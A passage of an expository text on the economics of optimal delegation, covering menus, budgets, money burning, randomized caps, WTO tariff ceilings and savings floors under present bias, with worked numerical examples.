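With a budget of 4, the operator buys C for job 1 and B for the others, and the company's average payoff is 3.33. With a budget of 1, he can buy only A, and the average is the same. The company would do better to permit A and C but not B. The operator would then buy C for job 1 and A for job 2. He would be indifferent between A and C for job 3, and if he buys A, the company's average payoff is 4.

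In this case, the best budget achieves 83% of what the best menu does. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart proved that when the options' values are independent, the best threshold achieves at least a third. This guarantee fails if the agent has an outside option of random value that the principal cannot forbid, such as hiring a machine from someone else.

The comparison is with the best menu, which may be poor. Suppose each of ten options is worth 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and the biases are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. The agent always takes the permitted option with the largest bias, because biases differ by at least 2 and values by at most 1. Every menu therefore gives the principal 0.1 on average. If she could see the values, she would get about 0.65. She would get the same 0.65 without knowing the biases if she could verify the value of the agent's proposal and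 refused anything worthless.

A company might accept a simple budget because the best menu is hard to find. *Algorithmic Delegation* proves that even a reasonably good menu is computationally hard to find when the two parties' payoffs can vary in any way with the state. The problem is easier when biases are known and values are independent, and *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) develops methods for finding nearly optimal menus in that case. It also considers random biases.

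## Investment in an unfamiliar market

A firm is entering a market where it has never done business. Its local manager will see how good conditions are and decide how much to invest. Headquarters knows that he wants to invest up to b more than it does. It doesn't know how likely each market condition is, whereas the director in the earlier investment case knew how often good projects came along.

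This kind of ignorance can justify two seemingly perverse tools, setting the manager's limits by lottery and making him waste effort on large requests. Both can discourage large requests without a payment.

### Waste instead of payments

If headquarters knows that all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the bias is 0.2, then the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.029.

Headquarters could drop the cap and instead require a written justification for any investment above 0.4. Suppose that writing it adds ½(a − 0.4)² to the manager's loss when he invests a. Nobody will read the justification, so the effort is wasted, which economists call *money burning*. In states above 0.2, he now invests (2θ + 0.8)/3 instead of θ + 0.2. In the best state, that is 0.93 instead of 1.2.

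The value of this requirement depends on who bears the burden of the writing. If the burden on headquarters is a quarter of the burden on the manager, headquarters' expected loss, including the waste, falls to 0.026. If the two burdens are equal, the loss rises to 0.054. In this model, money burning can improve on the best cap only if headquarters bears less than half as much as the manager. If the manager bore the whole burden, 2b per unit invested would make him choose exactly what headquarters wants. Ambrus and Egorov (2017) and Amador and Bagwell (2020) study money burning in delegation more fully.

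Under quadratic loss, a lottery over investments works in the same way. If the amount invested has mean m and variance v, headquarters expects to lose (m − θ)² + v and the manager expects to lose (m − θ − b)² + v. Variance therefore adds the same amount to both losses, and in this example that amount is too large for a lottery to benefit headquarters. In *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers* (2009), Kovác and Mylovanov proved more generally that the best mechanism involves no lottery if payoffs are quadratic and the bias and the distribution of states satisfy a regularity condition. Their 2006 working paper, however, has an example in which lotteries come arbitrarily close to the outcome the principal would choose with full information.

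### What a fixed set can guarantee

Now suppose that headquarters knows nothing about the odds and that the bias is exactly b, a number between 0 and 1. He and colleagues judge each rule by its worst-case expected loss over all possible distributions of the state. One of these distributions makes the worst state certain, so the worst-case expected loss equals the loss in that state.

No fixed delegation set can guarantee a loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the manager makes the same investment in every state, headquarters loses at least 1/4 in one of the two extreme states. If his investment varies with the state, the set usually contains his favourite amount for some state, and headquarters loses b² in that state. If it doesn't, he sometimes jumps to an amount above 1 + b, and headquarters loses even more.

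Headquarters can therefore do no better than to let the manager choose freely when b is below 1/2 and to fix the investment at 1/2 when b is larger. A cap below 1, which was useful in the benchmark model, does not improve the guarantee. It reduces the loss in some good markets, but in the poorest market the manager still overinvests by b.

### A lottery over two sets

In an example from He and colleagues, b = 1/2 and the best fixed set guarantees a loss of 1/4. With probability 1/3, headquarters fixes the investment at 1/4. With probability 2/3, it lets the manager invest any amount from 1/2 to 1. The manager learns which rule applies before choosing.

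| State | Loss if fixed at 1/4 | Loss if free between 1/2 and 1 | Expected loss under the lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.188 |

The fixed investment loses the most in good markets and the free choice loses the most in poor ones, so the mixture never loses more than 3/16 (about 0.188).

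### A default, a gap and a random interval

The best lottery lowers this to about 0.166. Under He and colleagues' optimal rule, every set the manager might face contains the same low *default* investment,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and excludes everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Above this gap, he may also get an interval whose floor and ceiling are random. The worst-case loss is a₀².

For b = 1/2, the default is 0.408 and the gap runs up to 0.592. A calculation from the paper's formulas gives these probabilities:

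- About 46% of the time, the manager gets only the default.
- About 43% of the time, he may also invest any amount from a floor, drawn between 0.592 and 1, up to 1.
- About 11% of the time, his only alternative to the default is a single amount between 1 and 1.592.

The gap keeps the manager at the default when the market is poor. In the worst market he would like to invest 0.5, which is equally far from 0.408 and 0.592. If headquarters allowed any amount between those two, he would choose it instead. An interval cannot keep him at the default, because if it contains the default and a higher amount, it also contains everything between them.

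As conditions improve, the manager's favourite amount rises, and he leaves the default once that amount passes the midpoint between the default and the floor. If the floor is 0.8, for example, he leaves the default in any state above 0.104. A random floor therefore varies how good the market has to be before he invests more.

The amounts above 1 are stranger, since headquarters never wants to invest that much. Like the unread justification, they make it less attractive to claim that conditions are good, because a manager who wants to invest 1 can sometimes avoid the default only by investing more than that.

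### How the variance does its work

Since only the mean and the variance of the investment matter to either party, the optimal rule for b = 1/2 can be summarised by those two numbers:

| State | Manager's favourite | Average investment | Variance | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.598 | 0.045 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
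| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.166 |

The average investment is always below the level the manager prefers, so he wants to claim that the market is better than it is. Headquarters deters him by attaching more variance to higher averages. For a small increase in the average, the variance has to rise by twice that increase times the distance between his preferred level and the average.

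Between states 0 and 0.5, the average gets closer to what headquarters wants, and the extra variance exactly offsets this gain. Above 0.5, the manager wants more than headquarters would want in any market. Responding further to his information would do more harm than good, so the average stops rising.

To prove that no other rule guarantees a smaller loss, He and colleagues construct a distribution of states that is as unhelpful as possible. Under this distribution, if headquarters learned only that the state was above some θ of at most 1 − b, it would want to invest θ + b, which is also the manager's favourite investment in state θ. Headquarters therefore gains nothing on average by adjusting how the investment responds to these states. He and colleagues show that every rule loses at least a₀² under this distribution, including rules that ask the manager for a report and then choose the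 investment by lottery.

The advantage over a fixed set depends heavily on the size of the bias:

| Bias b | Guarantee of the best fixed set | Guarantee of the best lottery | Gap above the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.198 to 0.202 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.285 to 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 0.408 to 0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.488 to 1.112 |

At a bias of 0.2, the lottery lowers the worst-case loss by only 2%, so headquarters might as well let the manager choose freely. At a bias of 0.5, it lowers the loss by a third.

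The guarantee can also lead to a larger expected loss when the odds are ordinary. With b = 1/2 and all states equally likely, the optimal lottery has an expected loss of 0.146, compared with 0.083 for fixing the investment at 1/2.

### When the size of the bias is unknown too

Headquarters may know only that the manager's bias is between 0 and b. He and colleagues prove that headquarters should then use the same rule, designed for a bias of b. This is true even if the bias depends on the state in a way headquarters does not know.

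The proof compares two managers who face the same set in the same state, one with a bias of b and one with a smaller bias b′. The less biased manager chooses some amount x, and the more biased one chooses y, which is at least as high. The less biased manager could have taken y and did not, so x is at least as close to θ + b′ as y is. Expanding the squares gives

(y − θ)² − (x − θ)² ≥ 2b′(y − x) ≥ 0.

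Headquarters therefore never loses more with the less biased manager, whatever set of choices it allows. But it cannot guarantee a smaller loss, because the manager's bias might be b.

This makes the rule easy to set, but the largest possible bias determines the rule, even if that bias is very unlikely. Under the rule for b = 1/2, even an unbiased manager must invest at least 0.408 in the worst market, and headquarters loses 0.166.

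The argument also requires that the manager want to invest more than headquarters does. If he instead wants to invest 0.5 less, his preferred investment in the best market is 0.5, so he stays at the default of 0.408 and headquarters loses 0.35.

### When the bias changes with the market

Headquarters may know how the manager's bias varies with market conditions. If the bias is small in poor markets and grows as they improve, He and colleagues find that headquarters can replace the single default with a range of amounts that the manager may always choose, with a random cap above it. For example, suppose the manager's favourite investment is 0.1 + 1.5θ. Under the optimal rule, he may always invest between 0.1 and 0.6, and headquarters draws a random cap between 0.6 and 1. Headquarters tolerates his bias in poor markets because the loss there is below the worst-case loss of 0.071.

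*Prior-Free Delegation* extends the analysis to a manager whose bias changes direction. If he overreacts to the market, headquarters should let him choose what he prefers near the state where he and headquarters agree, and use lotteries farther from that state.

If the manager reacts too little to market conditions, headquarters should use lotteries even where the two agree. For example, the timid manager from the first section has a favourite investment that rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. Leaving him free has a worst-case loss of 0.16, and allowing only 1/4 and 3/4 reduces it to 0.063. The best mechanism with lotteries reduces it to 0.049, according to the paper's formulas. In the middle state both parties want to invest 1/2, but the mechanism gives him a lottery with an average of 1/2 and a variance of 0.049. If he could get 1/2 for certain, he would be tempted to report a middling market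 whenever conditions were somewhat better or worse.

### Several unfamiliar markets at once

If one manager handles several new markets, headquarters might try using a ranking or a budget to link his decisions. Those rules achieved aligned delegation in the grading case, where the school knew the distribution of students' performances.

*Prior-Free Delegation* shows that linking cannot improve the guarantee if headquarters knows nothing about the joint distribution of the states. Headquarters then does best to apply the optimal single-market rule to each market separately.

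Conditions might be identical in every market, in which case ranking the markets would be uninformative and a budget could even do harm. For example, if the budget allows an average investment of 1/2 and every market is in state 1, the manager invests 1/2 in each, and headquarters loses 1/4 per market. More generally, when all the states are equal, any linked rule has the same average result as some rule for a single market, so it cannot do better than the best single-market rule.

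The proof assumes that the parties' preferences are the same in every market, apart from certain changes of scale or direction. The assumption still holds if the manager wants to invest 0.2 too much in one market and 0.2 too little in another. If he wanted 0.1 too much in one and 0.3 too much in the other, the proof would no longer apply, and linking might help.

Headquarters may not need to know much more before it benefits from linking markets, but knowing each market separately is not always enough. *Prior-Free Delegation* cites a related result by Gabriel Carroll (2017) that a principal who can use payments should screen the agent's characteristics separately when she knows the distribution of each but not how they are related.

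### When headquarters knows the average

A firm with experience in similar markets may know the average condition but not how conditions vary around it. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) found that the best rule is then much simpler. Headquarters draws a cap at random, tells the manager what it is and lets him invest any amount up to it.

In Jia's model, the state is the manager's favourite investment, which lies between 0 and 1, and headquarters always wants to invest b less. Suppose b = 0.25 and the manager's favourite is 0.5 on average. The optimal cap is random. It is 0.75 with probability 1/2, 0.25 with probability 0.07, and otherwise somewhere in between. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.054. No fixed cap can guarantee a loss below 0.0625, which is also what headquarters would lose by letting the manager choose freely.

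The random cap works because it makes the expected loss fall in a straight line as the manager's favourite rises. The loss is 0.0625 when his favourite is 0.25, 0.046 when it is 0.75, and, on the same line, 0.037 when it is 1. A distribution that puts more weight on bad states must also put more weight on good ones to keep the same average, so the higher and lower losses cancel out. At any favourite where headquarters' loss is not on this line, it is below it.

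The default and the gap protect headquarters against a market that is nearly always poor. An average above b rules that market out, so headquarters needs neither if it knows the average is above b. If the average is below b, a random cap is no longer enough, and Jia adds a further lottery over the final investment. Jia also finds the worst possible average, which is always below b, and uses it to derive the same guarantee that He and colleagues found for a principal who knows nothing about the distribution.

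Randomizing the cap helps only because the distribution is uncertain. If the distribution were known, the expected loss from a random cap would be an average of the losses from fixed caps, so the best fixed cap would do at least as well.

### Can headquarters stick to a lottery?

Jia concedes that legal caps are rarely set by an actual lottery. A manager who gets a low limit by chance may reasonably ask why, and headquarters can't give him a reason based on his project.

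Headquarters may also want to ignore the lottery's result, judging by its own worst-case criterion. In the example with two sets, the lottery guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.188 before the draw. If the draw then fixes the investment at 1/4, the worst-case loss is 0.563, and headquarters could reduce it to 0.25 by leaving the manager free. If the manager expects headquarters to do this, the lottery no longer protects it. The optimal rule has the same problem in the 46% of draws that leave him only the default.

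One reply is to randomise across many cases. Jia suggests varying the terms of otherwise comparable loans or projects. A firm entering thirty markets could fix the investment in ten of them and give the managers in the other twenty some freedom. It could then defend a stable policy rather than a single coin toss, though it would still treat similar managers differently. The assignment must also be unrelated to local conditions, which is hard to ensure if managers can lobby for a better assignment. Jia notes that banks have randomised credit-line extensions in large field experiments, so assigning limits at random is at least practical.

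He and colleagues show that headquarters can also run their rule as an approval procedure. Headquarters announces a randomly drawn floor, and the manager either keeps the default or applies for more. An application succeeds with a fixed probability, about 54% when b = 1/2, and the manager then chooses from an interval starting at that floor. They compare this with firms that review large projects in stages, and suggest that it may help explain why capital spending clusters at low and high levels. But real committees are supposed to approve projects on their merits, while approval in the model is random. Clustering could also reflect the fixed costs of changing a plant's capacity, so it is weak evidence that firms use such lotteries.

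Money burning is more practical than drawing lots. Because variance lowers both parties' payoffs by the same amount, headquarters can replace a random investment with a certain one and add paperwork that lowers each side's payoff by as much as the variance would have. With b = 1/2, the manager could invest 0.408 without paperwork, or up to 0.75 with it. For 0.75, the paperwork has to lower each side's payoff by 0.104. The guarantee is still 0.166. However, headquarters has to be able to measure the burden, and it must not waive the paperwork once the manager has asked for the money, even though a waiver would then make both of them better off.

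## Tariff ceilings in trade agreements

For most products, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promises not to charge a tariff above a stated maximum, called the *bound* tariff. The rate it actually charges, which may be lower, is the *applied* tariff. The bound tariff is a cap, like the director's limit on her manager's investment.

Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, asked when a tariff ceiling is the best limit that governments could agree on. In their model, the members of the agreement are jointly the principal, and the agent is a single government that sets its own tariff. The state, which only that government observes, is the political pressure it feels to protect a domestic industry. The other members cannot pay it to resist that pressure, since WTO rules do not require money transfers and members rarely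 use them to settle disputes.

### What the other governments do not know

A tariff raises the profit π of domestic producers. The importing government's payoff is

γπ + b(π),

where b(π) is the benefit to its consumers plus the tariff revenue, and γ is the weight that political pressure gives to profits. If γ = 1, a dollar of profit counts the same as any other dollar. The members' joint payoff is

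γπ + b(π) + v(π),

where v(π) is the welfare of the exporting country. A higher tariff lowers v because it reduces demand and pushes down the price that foreign producers receive. The importing government ignores this harm, so it wants a higher tariff than would be best for the members jointly.

The members do not know the level of pressure, γ, but they have a prior over it. They know that the government is always biased toward higher tariffs, and they can calculate the size of this bias for any γ. The model is therefore about uncertainty over the state, not over the bias.

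Under the joint payoff, political pressure also counts as a good reason for a tariff, and the case for discretion depends on this. If the members gave profits no extra weight, they would want free trade at every level of pressure, and the best ceiling would be zero.

### Why a ceiling is better than an exact tariff

A tariff ceiling is at least as good for the members of a trade agreement jointly as an exact tariff at the same level. A government that wants to charge more than that level charges the same amount under either rule. The outcomes differ only when the government wants to charge less, which the ceiling lets it do. Because the government never wants a tariff below the jointly best one, this reduction makes the members jointly better off.

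Amador and Bagwell illustrate their results with a model by Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in which supply and demand are linear. Suppose that γ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1.6, and that the product costs $100 under free trade. Their formulas give these tariffs at three levels of pressure:

| Pressure γ | Jointly best tariff | Tariff the government wants | Tariff under the best ceiling |
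| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | $0 | $8.75 | $8.75 |
| 1.3 | $10.61 | $16.41 | $16.41 |
| 1.6 | $22.58 | $24.73 | $16.41 |

The best ceiling is $16.41, and it binds when the pressure γ is above 1.3. Pressure averages 1.45 in those cases, and $16.41 is the jointly best tariff at that average. The ceiling therefore meets the condition that Ball and Gao gave for the best cap in the benchmark model.

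If the members' expected loss without an agreement is 100, the best ceiling reduces it to 93. The best exact tariff, $10.61, raises it to 115. The ceiling helps so little because the bias shrinks as pressure rises. Under strong pressure, even the jointly best tariff stops most of the trade, so a higher tariff has few exports left to harm.

### When no other limit does better

Amador and Bagwell prove that a ceiling is better than any other set of permitted tariffs under four conditions:

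- A higher tariff always harms the exporting country, by an amount that does not depend on the pressure.
- The government's payoff is at most twice as concave as the joint payoff.
- Strong pressure is at least as likely as weak pressure.
- The best ceiling binds at some levels of pressure but not at all of them.

The second condition matters because a gap makes the applied tariff more variable, which hurts the members less if their joint payoff is less concave. In the linear example, the joint payoff is two-thirds as concave as the government's, so the condition holds.

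The third condition is stricter than necessary. In the linear example, the density of γ can fall at a proportional rate of up to 1/(7/4 − γ). At the lowest pressure, this limit is a fall of about an eighth for each 0.1 increase in γ. If the density falls faster than the limit where the ceiling does not bind, a narrow gap helps, as in the benchmark model. The density may well fall that fast, since strong political pressure could be rare.

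A gap in the permitted tariffs could serve as an escape clause, with a low ceiling for normal times and a single high tariff for emergencies. Suppose the level of pressure, γ, can only be 1 or 1.6, and the agreement permits only a tariff of zero or $22.58. A government under weak pressure wants $8.75, which is closer to zero than to $22.58, so it chooses free trade. A government under strong pressure chooses $22.58. Each choice is jointly best at that level of pressure, so this rule is better than any ceiling. But if every level of pressure between 1 and 1.6 is equally likely, the expected loss under this rule is about three times the loss with no agreement.

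### Why the best agreement avoids waste

The agreement could let a government exceed its tariff ceiling after it completes a wasteful procedure. Amador and Bagwell show that this would not help under their conditions, and the linear example shows why.

Just above the ceiling of $16.41, each extra dollar of domestic profit costs the exporting country 15 cents and gains a government under pressure γ a total of γ − 1.3 dollars. To limit the higher tariff to governments with γ above some level g, the procedure must cost them g − 1.3 dollars per extra dollar of profit. After that cost, they keep γ − g dollars, which averages (1.6 − g)/2. Since g is at least 1.3, that average is at most 15 cents, so the governments' average net gain never exceeds the exporting country's loss.

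A payment to the exporting country would be less wasteful. Amador and Bagwell consider payments that only partly reach the recipient, and find that the ceiling remains optimal if the fraction that arrives is small enough. Under their conditions, the limit in this example is one-half. If more than half of each payment arrived, the members could improve on the ceiling by selling permission to exceed it.

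### If the members misjudge the pressure or the harm

The best ceiling is very sensitive to the members' beliefs about pressure. In the example, if the highest possible γ is 1.5 instead of 1.6, the best ceiling is $8.75 and it always binds; if it is 1.7, the best ceiling is $24.73. If members expect a maximum of 1.6 when it is really 1.7, they set the ceiling too low, and their expected loss is about a fifth higher than with no agreement. The best rule has the same form in all these cases, but the members need good estimates to set its level.

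Negotiators can be less certain about why tariffs harm other countries, because a ceiling can be optimal under more than one explanation. Amador and Bagwell also studied industries in which each firm sells its own variety of a product and a tariff shifts sales from foreign to domestic firms without changing export prices. A ceiling is again optimal when strong pressure is at least as likely as weak pressure, the best ceiling sometimes binds, and consumers substitute readily enough between varieties. The required elasticity of substitution is at least 3, and most of the estimates they cite are between 4 and 9. *Tariff Revenue and Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2012) considers governments whose private information is about how much they need the revenue, which may be more realistic for some developing countries.

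A ceiling may not be the best rule if the agent's bias changes direction. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives a test for whether a set of permitted actions with gaps is optimal. In one example, the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent wants an action equal to the state. The principal wants 0 in low states and 1 in high ones, with a quick transition in the middle. If the transition runs from 3/8 to 5/8, she should permit only actions up to 0.073 or from 0.927 to 1.

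They do not apply this example to tariffs. It would fit a government that gives too much protection to industries in mild difficulty and too little to those near collapse. The tariff model rules this out because its government never wants too low a tariff. Members who doubted that would have a reason to reconsider the ceiling.

### How much room governments have

In *Tariff binding and overhang*, Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015) compared bound and applied tariffs in 108 WTO members, using 2007 data. A *tariff line* is a product category with its own rate.

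| Applied tariff | Share of tariff lines | Share of imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the ceiling | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| At the ceiling | 15.3% | 50.9% |
| Above the ceiling | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| No ceiling | 29.1% | 14.1% |

The average ceiling was 28.9% and the average applied tariff was 8.8%. The tariff lines above their ceilings mostly reflect special protection measures, such as anti-dumping duties, and new members that were still phasing in their commitments. According to Beshkar and colleagues, the original members' ceilings have hardly changed since 1995. These figures cover the tariffs that members must charge one another equally. Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* (2025), citing that year's WTO tariff survey, reports that such terms still apply to 74% of world trade.

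The gap between actual tariffs and their ceilings is large enough to matter. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum.

### What predicts a wide gap

Beshkar and colleagues extended the delegation model to countries with different degrees of market power, meaning the power to push down the price of imports by buying less. A powerful importer does more harm with its tariffs, so it should have a lower ceiling and less room beneath it. Suppose that pressure adds between 0 and 0.4 to the weight on profits, with every value equally likely, and that the other parameters are fixed at plausible values. A calculation in their model then gives:

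| Fall in the import price if the country buys 1% less | Best ceiling | How often it binds | Average gap | Tariff wanted under the strongest pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 22.5% | 16% | 9.1 points | 27.5% |
| 0.05% | 18.8% | 42% | 4.1 points | 31.3% |
| 0.10% | 12.5% | 89% | 0.1 points | 37.5% |
| 0.12% | 11.1% | Always | None | 40.0% |

Nearly all tariffs in the United States, the European Union and Japan were at their ceilings, while the median country had only 5% of its tariff lines at the ceiling. Beshkar and colleagues estimate that raising a country's share of world imports in a product from the median to the 75th percentile lowers its ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points. Politically unstable countries have higher ceilings and wider gaps between those ceilings and the tariffs they apply, which fits the idea that they need more room to respond to pressure.

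A more demanding test concerns products whose tariffs have always been at the ceiling. The theory predicts that market power does not affect the ceiling for these products, because their best ceiling depends only on average pressure and the domestic cost of the tariff. Beshkar and colleagues found no significant effect for these products and a clear negative effect for the others.

Still, their evidence on pressure itself is indirect. The instability index covers whole countries and cannot separate strong pressure from variable pressure. In 17% of countries, no tariff was at its ceiling. The theory can explain this if those countries have almost no market power, but the data would look much the same if nobody had bothered to negotiate their ceilings down.

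### Other reasons for ceilings

Besides private information, the cost of writing contracts could explain tariff ceilings (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010). Even if everyone can observe the pressure, a treaty that specifies a tariff for every circumstance is expensive to write, and a ceiling leaves some flexibility without that expense. Beshkar and colleagues' results do not rule out this explanation, because market power could also affect the value of a more detailed treaty.

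Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare argue that a government may want a tariff ceiling to protect itself from its own lobbies. If investors expect protection, they put too much capital into the protected industry. Because the government can charge less than the ceiling, the industry has to keep lobbying for its tariff, which makes investing in it less attractive. But in their model governments always charge the ceiling rate, so it cannot explain why some governments charge less.

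Lake and Linask (2015), in *Domestic political competition and binding overhang in developing countries*, explain why applied tariffs vary below the ceiling. In their model, one group of producers has captured the government but makes concessions on tariffs when the opposing group threatens to lobby. They use this to explain why tariffs in developing countries rise in booms and fall in recessions, contrary to the usual view. This pattern would be harder to explain if governments raised tariffs mainly to help industries through bad times.

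A ceiling above the applied tariff can also help exporters by limiting how much worse their market access can become. Some models predict that this encourages more firms to start exporting. Amador and Bagwell's model leaves out this benefit of reduced risk, which would favour lower ceilings than theirs.

Safeguards and similar measures let governments temporarily exceed a tariff ceiling if they can show a reason. Beshkar and Bond (2017) treat these measures and the room under the ceiling as two forms of flexibility. Members can set tight ceilings and rely on exceptions if others can easily check the reason, but they need to leave more room if checking is hard.

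### When a large member ignores its ceiling

In the delegation model, a government cannot charge more than its ceiling, but in reality it can, and the countries with the tightest ceilings have the most to gain from doing so. The most powerful importer in the calculation above has a ceiling of 11.1% but wants a tariff of 40% under the strongest pressure. The least powerful wants only 5 points more than its ceiling.

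The United States had almost no room under its ceilings when it began imposing new tariffs on nearly every country in 2025. By April, its trade-weighted average tariff had reached 23%, about ten times the level a year earlier. The administration cited national security and economic emergencies. In one of the orders collected by the Jean Monnet Program, it blamed "large and persistent" trade deficits, which other governments can also observe. The model's reason for allowing discretion is that only the importing government can see the pressure it faces, and that reason does not apply to trade deficits.

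A WTO member may not charge a tariff above its bound rate unless an exception applies. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its earlier tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so the rulings have had no binding effect.

American courts have done more to restrain the tariffs, without enforcing the ceilings. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law used for the broadest tariffs does not authorise the president to impose them. The administration then introduced a temporary general tariff under a different law. The case was about how much power Congress had given the president, a delegation problem separate from the one posed by tariff ceilings. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation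 Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) studies a related problem, the delegation of authority to negotiate tariffs under US laws passed since 1934, and gives conditions under which a cap is the best limit on that authority.

Exporters can no longer treat tariff ceilings as the worst case once a large member ignores them. Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump's executive orders and actions on trade and tariffs, 2025-2026* records an order in November 2025 that changed the scope of the tariffs on Brazil. Another order, on December 31, delayed the furniture tariffs the president had ordered in September for a year. The United States has also negotiated separate terms with countries including the United Kingdom and Malaysia.

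Other members have few lawful ways to respond quickly. Those with room under their ceilings may raise their tariffs, but the rule of equal treatment requires them to do so against every member, not only the United States. The European Union and Japan have hardly any room to do this, because nearly all their tariffs are already at the ceiling in Beshkar and colleagues' data.

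## Savings floors, inflation ceilings and deficit limits

People who plan to start saving next month often change their minds when the month comes. Economists treat the earlier self as the principal and the later self as the agent. The later self knows how urgently she needs the money, but she also gives the present too much weight. The same conflict arises when a society writes a rule for its future governments.

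This excessive weight on the present is called *present bias*. In the usual model, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor β below 1. Suppose β is 0.7, and in January she considers setting aside $100 in June that will be worth $120 to her in July. Both dates are in the future, so she values the two amounts at $70 and $84 and plans to save. In June, she values the $100 in full and the $120 still at $84, so she spends the money.

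In January she could commit to saving a fixed amount. But if her car breaks down in June, she may be right to spend the $100.

### A minimum-savings rule

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom the earlier self should leave. The person divides a fixed sum between spending c now and saving k for later. Her earlier self values the outcome at

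θU(c) + W(k),

where θ is her current need, which only the later self will observe. The later self maximizes θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The earlier self can rule out some ways of dividing the money, but she cannot arrange for insurance or payments that depend on her need.

Suppose she has $1,000, both U and W are logarithms, β is 0.7, and her need is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule is then a floor of $464 on savings, which caps her spending at $536:

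| Need θ | Spending the earlier self wants | Spending the later self wants | Spending under the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $333 | $417 | $417 |
| 1.0 | $500 | $588 | $536 |
| 1.5 | $600 | $682 | $536 |

The floor binds when her need is above 0.81. Her need averages 1.15 in those cases, and $464 is what her earlier self would save if she knew only that average. This is Ball and Gao's condition for the best cap, applied to savings.

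Compared with an ideal division of the money in every state, the floor costs her the equivalent of 0.7% of the $1,000. Complete freedom would cost her 1.5%, and committing to save exactly half would cost her 1.1%.

A later self with need θ chooses what the earlier self would choose with the larger need θ/β. If β is 0.7 and the greatest possible need is 1.5, a later self with a need above 1.05 wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve at any possible need. Letting spending rise with need in this range would only add to the overspending. The best savings floor also binds at needs somewhat below 1.05.

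Stronger temptation calls for a higher floor:

| β | Best floor | How often it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $423 | 27% |
| 0.8 | $444 | 50% |
| 0.7 | $464 | 69% |
| 0.6 | $483 | 86% |
| 0.5 | $500 | Always |

To choose from this table, the earlier self has to know β. In the main model of Amador and colleagues, she does.

### When a floor is the best rule

A floor on savings is optimal if large needs are not too much rarer than small ones. Amador and colleagues proved that, in the range where the floor does not bind, the density f of the need must satisfy

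θf′/f ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

The density may fall by up to about 4.3% for each 1% increase in need if β is 0.7, and by up to 11% if β is 0.9, so a simple floor is more likely to be optimal when temptation is mild.

If the density falls faster than this, a gap in the permitted spending levels helps, as in the benchmark model. Amador and colleagues showed that no minimum-savings rule is optimal in that case.

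The best rule can also involve money burning. If need has three possible levels and the middle one is very rare, the earlier self may require the later self to waste some money whenever she claims the middle level, because she will rarely have to do so.

Ambrus and Egorov showed in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that waste can be optimal with only two levels of need, correcting Amador and colleagues, who believed it was never necessary in that case. Ambrus and Egorov also corrected a second result by showing that waste can be optimal at the highest level of need even when need varies continuously.

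A person can set a floor on her own savings by putting part of her wealth into an asset that she cannot sell until later. A parent or government could likewise set a minimum number of years of schooling, if children undervalue education but know more about what else they could do with their time.

### When the strength of temptation is unknown

Amador and colleagues also studied an earlier self who knows how likely each combination of need and temptation is, but not which one will occur. In this extension, people can resist temptation with effort, which a floor can also spare them. The best rule still requires everyone whose eagerness to spend is above some level to save the same amount. The best rule is again just a floor if the distribution satisfies a condition like the earlier one.

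Need and temptation can produce the same spending. If the later self does not resist temptation at all, her choice depends only on the ratio θ/β, so a person with a need of 1.4 and no present bias (β = 1) spends as much as one with a need of 0.7 and a β of 0.5.

In the $1,000 example, suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is still 0.7, but the best floor rises from $464 to $476. Strongly tempted people reach the floor even when their needs are ordinary, so the average need of people at the floor falls from 1.15 to 1.10. Uncertainty about the bias similarly tightened the director's cap on investment.

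### Accounts with different withdrawal penalties

A government that designs a pension system can also charge people for withdrawing money early. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, asked what penalties it should set. In their model, the government decides how much of each household's money goes into each account and shares the penalty revenue equally among all households. It knows how need and temptation are distributed in the population but cannot observe either in a particular household.

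If all households have the same β, a single account with a penalty of about 1 − β is nearly optimal. Suppose β is 0.6 and the penalty is 40%. A household that withdraws a dollar gets 60 cents to spend, but it values a dollar left in the account at 60 cents too. The penalty therefore offsets the present bias, and the household withdraws money only if its need justifies it. Such an account is exactly optimal if the value of retirement spending rises linearly.

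A single penalty works much less well if temptation varies. Beshears and colleagues simulated households with logarithmic utility and measured the gain from each system as a percentage of wealth, compared with leaving all the money freely available:

| System | Everyone has β = 0.6 | β varies evenly between 0.2 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
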